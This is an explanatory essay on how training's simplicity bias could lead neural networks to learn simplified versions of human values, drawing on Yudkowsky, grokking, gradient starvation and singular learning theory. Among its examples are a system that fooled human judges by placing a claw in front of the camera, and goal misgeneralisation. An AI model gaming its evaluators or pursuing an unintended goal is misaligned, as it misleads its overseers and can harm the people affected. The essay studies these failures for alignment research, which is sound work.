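# Simplicity pressure in neural network training and the learning of complex human values

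## The conflict between simple solutions and complex values

Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, learn their behaviour from examples. Many internal settings of a network can fit the same examples about equally well, and training tends to find the simple ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias. It is often useful, because a simple rule that fits past cases will usually fit new ones too. But it has become a worry in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because human values seem to contain many exceptions and trade-offs. A network might therefore learn a simpler version of these values that matches them in almost all cases but goes wrong in the rest.

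Before modern neural networks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2007 that human values have no short description. In 2025 a group of mathematicians and machine learning researchers combined this idea with a theory of how networks learn. They claimed that training could settle on a simplified version of the intended values even when the training data single out the correct version.

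### How training fits a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes an input, such as text converted to numbers, passes it through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Large models have billions of them. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data, and a training program changes the weights to reduce it.

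The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a small step downhill and repeats:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The smallest case has one weight, w, and predicts y as w times x. Suppose the only example is x = 2, y = 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. More steps bring w close to 3. A language model is trained the same way, but with billions of weights and a small random batch of examples at each step. The random batches are why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

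The program can compute only the empirical loss, the average loss over the sample, but developers care about the population loss, the average over everything the data source could produce.

A neural network's concepts form during training, as the loss falls, rather than being written into the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning as using large amounts of computation to help models learn complex relationships and abstract features from very large datasets. A learned representation is the internal pattern of activity, produced by trained weights, that encodes a property of the network's input. In *You Are What You Eat*, the paper that makes the claim about simplified values, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point to representations that researchers have found for individual people, emotions and programming concepts. They expect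 the inside of a network to look more like a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb than like clean code.

A network can therefore have a representation of privacy that handles ordinary cases well but blurs distinctions in unusual ones. Fidelity here means how well a representation preserves the distinctions in people's values, including in rare cases.

### How developers shape behaviour through data

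A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. This training alone does not make the model an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first stage of training, continues a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

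One form of further training is fine-tuning, in which developers continue gradient descent on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as requests paired with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a model that can already follow requests. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores outputs. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Fine-tuning on example answers works token by token, while RLHF works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid. Lambert notes that the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in that only partly matches the true aim.

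Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI, another common variant, replaces some of the human judgements with a model's own, guided by written principles. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that all these methods work by changing the data the model effectively trains on, and *Patterning* (2026) describes them in the same way. Developers choose the examples, comparisons and principles, but gradient descent produces the weights, so developers control the result only indirectly.

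That control can fail in ways the developers did not foresee. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* reports on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs whose builders were trying to make the best models they could. Training on Dolci with DPO raised general performance but also made models less robust against certain harmful requests. Such effects matter more as this stage of training becomes more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent capability gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training.

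### The complexity and fragility of value

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair wants his mother out of a burning building. The device cannot take instructions in English, so he specifies the outcome as his mother's distance from the centre of the building, with farther being better. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he adds a condition against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out one bad outcome but still allows others, because he also cares about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else that he did not think to mention.

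Yudkowsky concludes from this that human values have no short description, so leaving parts out changes the judgements that follow from them. A finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, but it would be long. He measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in question. This thesis is now called complexity of value. In a May 2024 note, Yudkowsky added that the essay concerns what an AI would have to want, and that he had never meant it as a claim about what an AI could understand or predict. A system might describe human values very well and still not act on them.

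In a later essay, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claims that the loss of certain single parts of human value, though not of every part, would destroy nearly all the value of the future. He imagines a mind that holds almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether anything real lies behind them, so it feels it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether that is possible. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which he wrote the same month, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most likely parts of this kind.

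Complexity and fragility are separate theses. A long description of values could still be robust to small errors, as a long novel survives the loss of a page. Fragility also depends on how hard a mind pursues its values, since the boredom example ends badly only because the mind optimises without limit.

Readers disputed the boredom example early on. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *What is human morals and metamorals?* argued that a creature of roughly human ability that keeps repeating itself is probably stuck at a poor solution, so any capable mind would have practical reasons to avoid repetition. Yudkowsky had already argued in the essay that an efficient maximiser would explore only as long as exploring was useful and then exploit the best option it had found, whereas people want novelty for its own sake. Boredom appears throughout human writing, so the question for a network trained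 on that writing is instead whether boredom survives training.

These essays argue from cases rather than measurements, and their conclusion rests on how implausible a short formula for human values looks after enough cases. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopaedia entry on the thesis, makes the sharper claim that nobody could encode the philosopher William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods in one page of Python code. The entry concedes that nobody can establish this definitively without first settling what makes something valuable. How complex values are for a network that already knows a great deal about people is a separate, contested question.

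### Two rules for sharing personal information

For example, an assistant might answer messages for a large employer and have access to the staff records. Its designers want it to share personal information only when the person asking needs it for their work, the person it concerns has agreed or would expect it to be shared for that purpose, the answer contains no more than the purpose requires, and nothing in the request suggests that someone could come to harm. A medical emergency or a court order can override missing consent, each within limits.

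Another rule has only one condition: share the information if the request comes from a verified staff account. Most requests are routine, such as a payroll clerk asking for bank details or a stranger asking for information he shouldn't get. Suppose the two rules give the same answer to 999 of 1,000 requests. In the remaining one, the one-condition rule gives a verified employee the new address of a colleague who moved house to get away from him.

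The aligned solution is a setting of the weights that implements the full rule. A simplified solution implements only the single condition. It matches the intended behaviour on most training inputs but misses some of the distinctions the full rule makes. An assistant could end up with the simplified solution for two different reasons.

One is underspecification, where several solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. If one request in 1,000 separates the two rules, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of including none that do. With 5,000 requests, the chance is below 1%. But if the designers collect requests only from the payroll office, where the difficult case never arises, collecting more from that office will not help. Whenever the data don't separate the rules, something else, such as simplicity bias,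 determines which one the network learns. In principle, the designers can fix this by finding cases where the rules differ and adding them to the training data, though this is laborious.

The other possibility is harder to deal with, because training may settle on the simpler rule even when the data completely specify the intended behaviour. Suppose the designers have 100,000 requests, all labelled with the correct answer, and the two rules give different answers on about 100 of them. The simplified solution gets those 100 wrong, while the aligned solution gets everything right and has the lowest loss on both the sample and the population. But learning the full rule reduces the loss only slightly, since it removes an error that occurs once in a thousand requests, and it requires the network to represent consent, purpose and danger. Testing may not reveal the problem either, because the simplified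 assistant would score 99.9% on new requests from the same source, which most developers would take for success.

In both situations the training signal is correct as far as it goes, but training signals are often wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which human feedback was supposed to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human judges rewarded it because this looked like a successful grasp. Better feedback would address that failure, but it would not by itself address the harder case above, in which the feedback is already correct.

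### The claim and its premises

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the best case designers could hope for, in which a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications together point to a single coherent way of behaving. They assume this behaviour is the unique minimum of the population loss. They argue that training could still find a simpler, less aligned solution, and perhaps remain there. Their argument draws on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, in which a penalty for complexity can outweigh a small misfit as long as the data are limited.

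The paper presents this as a proof of concept. With enough data, the same theory favours the aligned solution. Most of the paper's results concern Bayesian inference, and it acknowledges that SGD does not necessarily arrive at the weights that are most probable under Bayesian inference. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the theory to agents that learn from reward. The argument applies to real systems and real values only if four things are true.

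Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe deep networks' tendency to favour simple solutions as well documented. They compare learning to compression, which minimises the length of a rule plus the length needed to encode whatever the rule fails to predict. On their account, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only when better predictions save more length than the longer rule adds, and more data can make those savings large enough. One proposed cause of simplicity bias is efficiency pressure, the tendency of training to favour solutions that need smaller weights or fewer effective parameters over others with similar loss.

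**The conflict requires values to be complex for the network being trained.** This is a stronger requirement than Yudkowsky's thesis, which concerns Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, while efficiency pressure depends on what a particular network needs in order to represent something, and the two can differ. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) meets this difficulty when it considers modelling training as a preference for short programs, because the choice of reference programming language can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small. A claim that values are complex therefore needs to specify the network or programming language relative to which they are complex.

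**A simpler solution fits nearly as well.** Complexity alone does not guarantee this. For example, the rule for deciding whether a long string of random binary digits contains an odd number of ones has no simple approximation, because anyone who ignores even one digit will be right only half the time. Values seem different, because most of their fine distinctions concern uncommon situations and a crude rule handles the common ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call it reasonable to expect shortcuts among thousands of pages of specifications, but they do not demonstrate one in a model trained on human values.

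One error in a thousand is tolerable in many products, but an assistant that handles a million requests a day would make a thousand such errors daily, and in the staff records example each could put a person in danger. The rate could also rise, since people who discover that a verified account is enough will send more of the requests that exploit it. In a system that plans and acts, the dropped distinction can change what the system pursues. Ngo and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for an agent that, in new situations, competently advances a goal other than the intended one. How much is lost then depends on how hard the agent optimises, and formal models such as the one in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* set out conditions under which the loss can be catastrophic.

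## Why training favours simple and efficient solutions

Researchers use "simple" for several properties of a network, so a solution can be simple in one sense and complex in another. Training favours simplicity in most of these senses, but for different reasons, some of which depend on design choices that developers could change.

### Four measures of simplicity

Description length here means the Kolmogorov complexity of a function's outputs, the same measure Yudkowsky applied to human values. No general method can compute it, so experimenters usually list the outputs, compress the list with a standard algorithm and use the compressed length as an estimate.

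Weight norm measures the size of a network's weights. The usual version, the Euclidean or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Frequency measures how fast the output changes as the input varies, so a rapid wiggle has a higher frequency than a gentle slope. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, researchers often use sensitivity instead, which counts how many inputs would each change the output if flipped alone. A related measure is degree, the largest number of inputs multiplied together in a single term when the function is written as a polynomial.

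The number of effective parameters is the number of weights that a solution needs. In a small model, this may be the number of non-zero weights. The local learning coefficient extends the idea to large networks by using the shape of the loss around a solution.

Norm and parameter count can rank the same two solutions differently. Consider a model that multiplies each of five inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its only training example has the inputs (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the target 4. The weights (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both fit this example exactly. The first solution is simpler by parameter count because it has one nonzero weight instead of five, but the second has a smaller norm, about 1.4 compared with 2. The two solutions also predict different outputs for new inputs. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 1.

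Description length and sensitivity can also rank functions differently. Consider functions of seven binary digits, which have 128 possible inputs. The rule "answer yes if the number of ones is odd" takes one line of code, but flipping any digit changes the answer, so its sensitivity is seven, the highest possible. Another function answers no on all inputs except ten picked at random. On average, about one of the seven flips changes its answer, but a program for it has to list the ten exceptions, which takes about 48 bits. If human values resemble a regular rule with many arbitrary exceptions, they could be complex by description length and still fairly simple by sensitivity.

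### Random weights and simple functions

A network with random weights computes some function before any training, and simple functions turn up far more often than they would if all functions were about equally likely. The reason comes from the theory of computation. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular program L bits long is 2^(−L), so an output that a short program can produce appears much more often than one that needs a long program.

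Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, extended this argument from computer programs to many other processes that turn inputs into outputs. Their formula is

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

where P(x) is the chance that a random input produces the output x, K(x) is the estimated description length of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the process. If a is 1, every ten extra bits lower the limit about a thousandfold. The formula applies when the process itself has a short description and many inputs lead to the same output, among other conditions. In one test, on how short RNA molecules fold, fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures accounted for half of all the sequences. The formula sets only an upper limit, so a simple output can also be rare.

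In the same year, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) applied the idea to neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They treated the network's weights as the input and the function it computes with those weights as the output. Their network took seven binary inputs, for which there are about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. All the common functions had short descriptions. They estimated that the functions' probabilities ranged over 39 orders of magnitude, but this figure comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the probabilities the sample could measure.

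These networks had random weights, so the result does not directly apply to training. To extend it to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples roughly at random from the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the simplicity bias, which earlier studies could not do. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, using larger initial weights to weaken the bias. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the test inputs. Yet even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of description, so the complex functions are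 together much more likely than the simple ones unless the probability of each function roughly halves with every bit.

The 64 training examples were consistent with 2^64 functions, and the networks with the stronger bias usually learned one that was simpler than the correct function. This is a very small example of the underspecified version of the staff records problem.

Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with random sampling of weights and found that the two led to broadly similar functions. But they think SGD adds useful biases of its own, which probably account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4. The relative contributions of SGD and random weights are still unsettled. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives guarantees of good generalisation for networks drawn at random from those that fit the data, without gradient descent, but it also cites a 2025 result in which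 gradient methods beat such sampling on matrix factorisation problems. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that each architecture favours functions of a particular level of complexity, which a designer could in principle set higher.

### Simple components come first

Networks also learn the simple parts of a task sooner. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which networks learned to reproduce a sum of ten waves of different frequencies. They fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves were up to ten times larger. After training, small random changes to the weights damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones. This suggests that high frequencies require many weights to be precisely coordinated, which would also explain why random weights so rarely produce them.

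Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explained this order mathematically for very wide networks. They split the remaining error into components that each shrink at their own rate, and showed that low-degree components shrink faster for one standard type of input. These rates can differ greatly. If each step removes 10% of what remains of one component and 0.1% of what remains of another, the fast component falls to a hundredth of its starting size after 44 steps and the slow one after about 4,600. A developer who stops training at step 44 gets a network that has learned almost all of the fast component but only about 4% of the slow one.

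The pattern also holds outside these early settings. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured it in modern image classifiers. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that it also appears with training algorithms quite different from SGD. But lower frequency is not always better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that changes that improved accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only close to the examples.

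*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) conjectures that a network's behaviour first matches a very simple model, then increasingly complex ones. In its test on photographs, a deep network's early progress matched what shallower networks could do, and the network kept this simpler knowledge even after it started to overfit. The right measure of complexity remains unclear, and the paper notes that it may depend on the data and the architecture. Reviewing the evidence, *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that transformers, the architecture behind language models, typically learn effects that involve a few inputs before effects that involve many, but calls the bias "still not fully explained".

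Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose a more specific measure called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of one, because each term adds a single input to those already found. The function x₁x₂x₃ on its own has a leap of three, because no input helps until the network uses all three. Abbe and colleagues conjecture, and prove for some cases, that with d inputs the training time grows roughly as d² for leaps of one or two and as d³ for a leap of three. With 100 inputs, d² is 10,000 and d³ is a million. By this measure, an exception that builds on a rule the network already has should be much easier to learn than one that depends on several new facts jointly.

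People learn in a similar order. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort pictures of eight bees into good and bad by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. A rule based on one feature worked for most of the bees but not all. Both the participants and small neural networks learned the bees that fitted the rule faster than the exceptions, and the sensitivity of the functions they used rose with practice. So a network that starts with the simple rule may still learn the exceptions, as long as training keeps pushing it to.

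### Gradient starvation

The push to learn a feature can disappear once the network has learned an easier one. With the usual classification loss, the correction from each example is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. At a starting probability of 0.5, an example contributes 0.5. Once an easy feature raises that probability to 0.99, the same example contributes 0.01, a fiftieth as much. Any second feature that could have explained the example now receives almost no gradient, so the network hardly learns it. This is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term, describes frequent features starving rare ones.

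*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the preference for simple solutions with points on a plane that belong to two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network uses both coordinates to draw a curved boundary. If the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes, the network uses the horizontal coordinate alone. Training for longer did not bring back the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), or a different optimiser or architecture.

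In the staff records example, checking for a verified account gives the right answer for 999 requests in 1,000. The network could also have learned something about purpose or consent from many of those requests, but they stop contributing to training once the easy check handles them. The simple rule gets the remaining request wrong, so that request still produces a nearly full correction. Gradient starvation alone therefore cannot make the simplified solution permanent when the data include such cases. It can greatly slow learning of the full rule, because the network has to learn almost all of it from the few difficult cases.

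### Weight decay and circuit efficiency

Developers often add an explicit penalty for large weights, called weight decay. Training then minimises

empirical loss + α × ½ × (weight norm)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The clearest account of what this does to competing solutions is by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, who worked at Google DeepMind. They wanted to explain grokking, a pattern that researchers first described in 2021. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, and then, after much more training with almost no visible change in the training loss, suddenly starts to get the new ones right.

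On Varma and colleagues' account, the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms that produce an answer. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Both get every training example right, but larger output scores, called logits, make the answers more confident and reduce the loss further. Larger logits normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. Training can lower the total loss by shifting weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. Grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, so the memorising circuit dominates at first and the general one later replaces it.

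Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. The general circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its squared norm doesn't need to grow with the dataset, whereas the memorising circuit has to store each example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a squared norm of 30 and the memorising circuit needs 0.03 per example to produce equally large logits. Memorising then needs a smaller squared norm with 500 examples (15 against 30) and twice as large a one with 2,000 (60 against 30). The two are equal at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size. The strength of the penalty cancels out of the comparison, so changing it should not change the critical size.

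They tested this mainly on small transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, a task with 12,769 possible questions. To study memorising by itself, they gave the questions random answers, so there was no rule to learn. To study the general circuit, they trained on large datasets and checked that nearly all of the output came from the known general method, which turns numbers into angles and adds them. For logits of a fixed size, the norm of the memorising networks rose with dataset size, while the norm of the general ones stayed level. Results varied a lot between runs with different random starting weights, and a few memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

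The theory also predicted two behaviours that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported before. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general rule loses it after further training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full set of questions until the networks answered all of them correctly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other questions fell sharply to nearly zero. That size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Nine other arithmetic and algebra tasks gave similar results, though less clear in some cases.

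The researchers had only removed examples, so nothing in the subset contradicted the general rule. Fine-tuning also continues training on a smaller dataset, so a narrow set of correct examples might in principle weaken a general rule that a model learned earlier. But the experiments used tiny networks and tasks with a single exact answer, so they do not show that this happens in language models.

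Semi-grokking is the other new behaviour. Near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, the theory allows but doesn't require a network to end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly finished with middling accuracy on new questions (83% in the run they show). Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they learned the rule completely.

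These runs also showed that the threshold depends on a network's starting point. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% accuracy on new questions, while networks that had already learned the general rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept". They also accept that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay, though more slowly. And a language model has many circuits of differing quality, with no clear gap between those that memorise and those that generalise.

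The dependence on data seems to extend beyond memorisation. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues tested their compression theory on a partly artificial benchmark and found that, with more training data, networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

In the arithmetic task, efficiency favours the solution the designers want, because one compact rule covers every case. This may be less true of human values. Where several exceptions follow from a shared principle, such as protecting people from violence, a circuit of fixed size could apply that principle to all of them. An exception that doesn't follow from a broader principle would have to be stored separately, like a memorised example, so efficiency pressure would make the network less likely to learn it.

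### Design choices that change the bias

Which solution is most efficient also depends on what the training penalises. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) reports grokking with penalties other than the Euclidean norm, including the L1 norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, and penalising it favours solutions with few non-zero weights. In the five-weight model, the L1 norm is 2 for the single weight and 3 for the spread-out weights, so an L1 penalty favours the single weight, the opposite of the Euclidean ranking.

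They showed that the wait between memorising and generalising is proportional to 1/(step size × penalty strength), so halving the penalty doubles the wait. When the correct solution used only a few inputs and the model was shallow, training with weight decay alone never found it, but training with an L1 penalty did. In several experiments the Euclidean norm rose while the network still generalised well, so a falling norm is not a dependable sign that a network has found the general rule, although some earlier work had suggested it was. These results don't contradict the broader idea in Varma and colleagues, but the relevant measure of efficiency may be something other than the Euclidean norm.

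Also in 2025, Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, traced much of the bias to the ReLU, a very common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They used a program to design new activation functions by repeatedly training a network with a candidate function, measuring the network's accuracy on examples held back from training, and adjusting the function to raise that accuracy.

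For image classification, the program found activation functions very close to ones already in wide use, and they barely improved results. ReLU networks seem to suit that task, perhaps because researchers developed them largely on images. The program's functions helped more on tasks where a small change in the input can require a very different output. On 16 datasets of tabular records, such as credit data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap by letting the networks learn more complex functions. On modular addition, they made networks learn about ten times faster and largely removed the delay that defines grokking.

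Their experiment on shortcuts is the closest to the problem of simplified values. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either one was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With an activation function designed to favour the photograph, the same network used the photograph much more. This result is more hopeful than the one in *Gradient Starvation*, where standard changes to training had no effect. But the improvement was partial, and with enough further training the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. The researchers also had to know which feature they wanted and needed test images that separated it from the other.

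All of these networks were small and fully connected. Teney and colleagues cite evidence that transformers and language models also have a simplicity bias. But they suggest that a language model's first layer, which gives each token its own adjustable set of numbers, may allow more complex functions than the rest of the network would favour.

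## When a simpler solution wins although the data favour the complex one

In the grokking experiments, both circuits get every training example right, so efficiency only determines which solution wins when both fit equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the stronger claim that a simplified solution can win even though it fits the data worse. They base this claim on a formula from singular learning theory for the amount of data Bayesian inference needs before it favours the better-fitting solution.

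### The Bayesian weight of a region

Gradient descent follows one setting of the weights at a time, whereas Bayesian inference gives a probability to every possible setting. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, φ(w), the probability of each setting w before any data arrive, such as a bell curve around zero for each weight. For each example, it then multiplies the probability of each setting by the probability that a network with those weights gives to the correct answer.

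The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples and measured in nats. (All logarithms in this section are natural unless stated otherwise.) If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the loss on that example is 0.01 nats, and if it gives 0.37, the loss is 1 nat. Multiplying these probabilities over n examples gives exp(−n ℓₙ(w)), where ℓₙ(w) is the empirical loss.

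Any single setting has almost no probability, so the useful comparison is between regions. Let U be the region around the simplified solution and V the region around the aligned solution. The weight of U adds up all the settings in it:

Zₙ(U) = ∫ exp(−n ℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over the settings w in U

The posterior probability of a region U, or its probability given the data, is its weight Zₙ(U) divided by the weight of all settings together. A region can have a large weight because a few of its settings fit the data extremely well or because a great many fit fairly well. The free energy of U is Fₙ(U) = −log Zₙ(U), so the region with the lower free energy is more probable.

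### The local learning coefficient

The number of settings that fit fairly well depends on the shape of the basin, the dip in the loss around a solution. Let u be the best setting in U, and let vol(ε) be the share of settings, weighted by the prior, whose loss is within ε of the loss at u. As ε shrinks, vol(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half the excess loss.

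Suppose a network has one weight and the loss near the bottom is w². The loss stays below ε on an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom is flatter, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, and λ is 1. But if the network doesn't use the second weight, the loss is still w₁² and λ is 1/2.

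In a classical statistical model with d weights, the learning coefficient λ is d/2. Each weight that the data pin down in the ordinary way adds a half to λ, and an unused weight adds nothing. In a neural network, λ can be far lower than d/2 because many weights can change, alone or in combination, without changing the output. For this reason, *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, equates simplicity with a smaller learning coefficient rather than fewer parameters. The local learning coefficient (LLC) also depends on the architecture and the data, so the same rule can have different LLCs in two networks.

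Researchers cannot compute the basin's volume directly in a large network, so they start from the trained weights, run gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point, and record how far the loss rises on average. The more the loss rises, the narrower the basin and the higher the estimated complexity. *Patterning* cites measurements by Urdshals and colleagues in models with billions of parameters.

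The LLC enters the free energy through the integral. If a setting's loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n, its factor in the integral is so small that it adds almost nothing. The weight of U is therefore roughly exp(−n ℓₙ(u)) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the best, and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

Fₙ(U) ≈ n ℓₙ(u) + λ(u) log n

This is a sketch, but Watanabe proved the same two leading terms under certain technical conditions. The first term penalises misfit and the second penalises complexity. Doubling the data doubles the misfit penalty but adds only 0.69λ to the complexity penalty.

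### The critical sample size

Subtracting one region's free energy from the other's gives the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable the simplified solution is:

log (pₙ(U) / pₙ(V)) ≈ Δλ log n − Δℓ n

Here Δλ is the amount by which the aligned solution's LLC is higher, and Δℓ is the amount by which the simplified solution's loss is higher. A positive result means that the simplified solution is more probable. The two are level when

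n / log n = Δλ / Δℓ

and the n that solves this equation is the critical sample size. With less data, the Bayesian preference is for the simplified solution. With more, it is for the aligned one, or as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues put it, we "get what we asked for".

The staff records example illustrates this with invented numbers. The full rule and the one-condition rule differ on one request in 1,000. Suppose each of these exceptions adds 1 nat to the simplified solution's loss, so Δℓ is 0.001. Suppose also that the aligned solution's LLC is higher by 40, which is what 80 extra weights would add if the data determined each of them. Then n / log n has to reach 40,000, which happens at about 527,000 requests.

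| Requests | Complexity advantage of the simplified solution (nats) | Its extra misfit (nats) | Log-odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 276 | 1 | +275 |
| 40,000 | 424 | 40 | +384 |
| 100,000 | 461 | 100 | +361 |
| 527,000 | 527 | 527 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 553 | 1,000 | −447 |

With the 100,000 correctly labelled requests in the original example, the simplified solution is still overwhelmingly more probable. The preference for it grows until there are about 40,000 requests, because up to that point each new request adds more to the penalty for complexity than to the penalty for misfit. A developer who doubled a dataset from 10,000 to 20,000 requests and saw no progress on the exceptions could wrongly conclude that more data does not help.

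The change is also abrupt. At 522,000 requests the simplified solution is about 100 times as probable as the aligned one, and at 532,000 that ratio is reversed. Elliott and colleagues, who extend the theory to reinforcement learning, compare such jumps to phase transitions in physics, like water freezing.

### What adding rare cases buys

If the designers collect data in which exceptions make up one request in 100, Δℓ rises to 0.01 and the critical sample size falls to about 42,600, less than a twelfth of the earlier figure. The number of exceptions in the data at the switch falls only from about 527 to 426. Each exception adds 1 nat to the difference in total loss, so the designers need about Δλ log n exceptions, and log n changes slowly with n.

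Enriching the data therefore mainly reduces the number of routine requests needed. Suppose the designers have 450,000 requests, including 450 exceptions. The simplified solution wins because its complexity advantage, 521 nats, exceeds its misfit of 450. If the designers discard nine-tenths of the routine requests, the complexity advantage falls to about 429 nats while the misfit stays at 450, so the aligned solution wins. If they started with about 200,000 requests, including only 200 exceptions, the same thinning would leave about 20,000 requests. The complexity advantage would be 396 nats and the misfit 200, so the simplified solution would still win. The designers would then have to find or write more exceptions, which may be hard when the cases are rare, private or difficult to judge.

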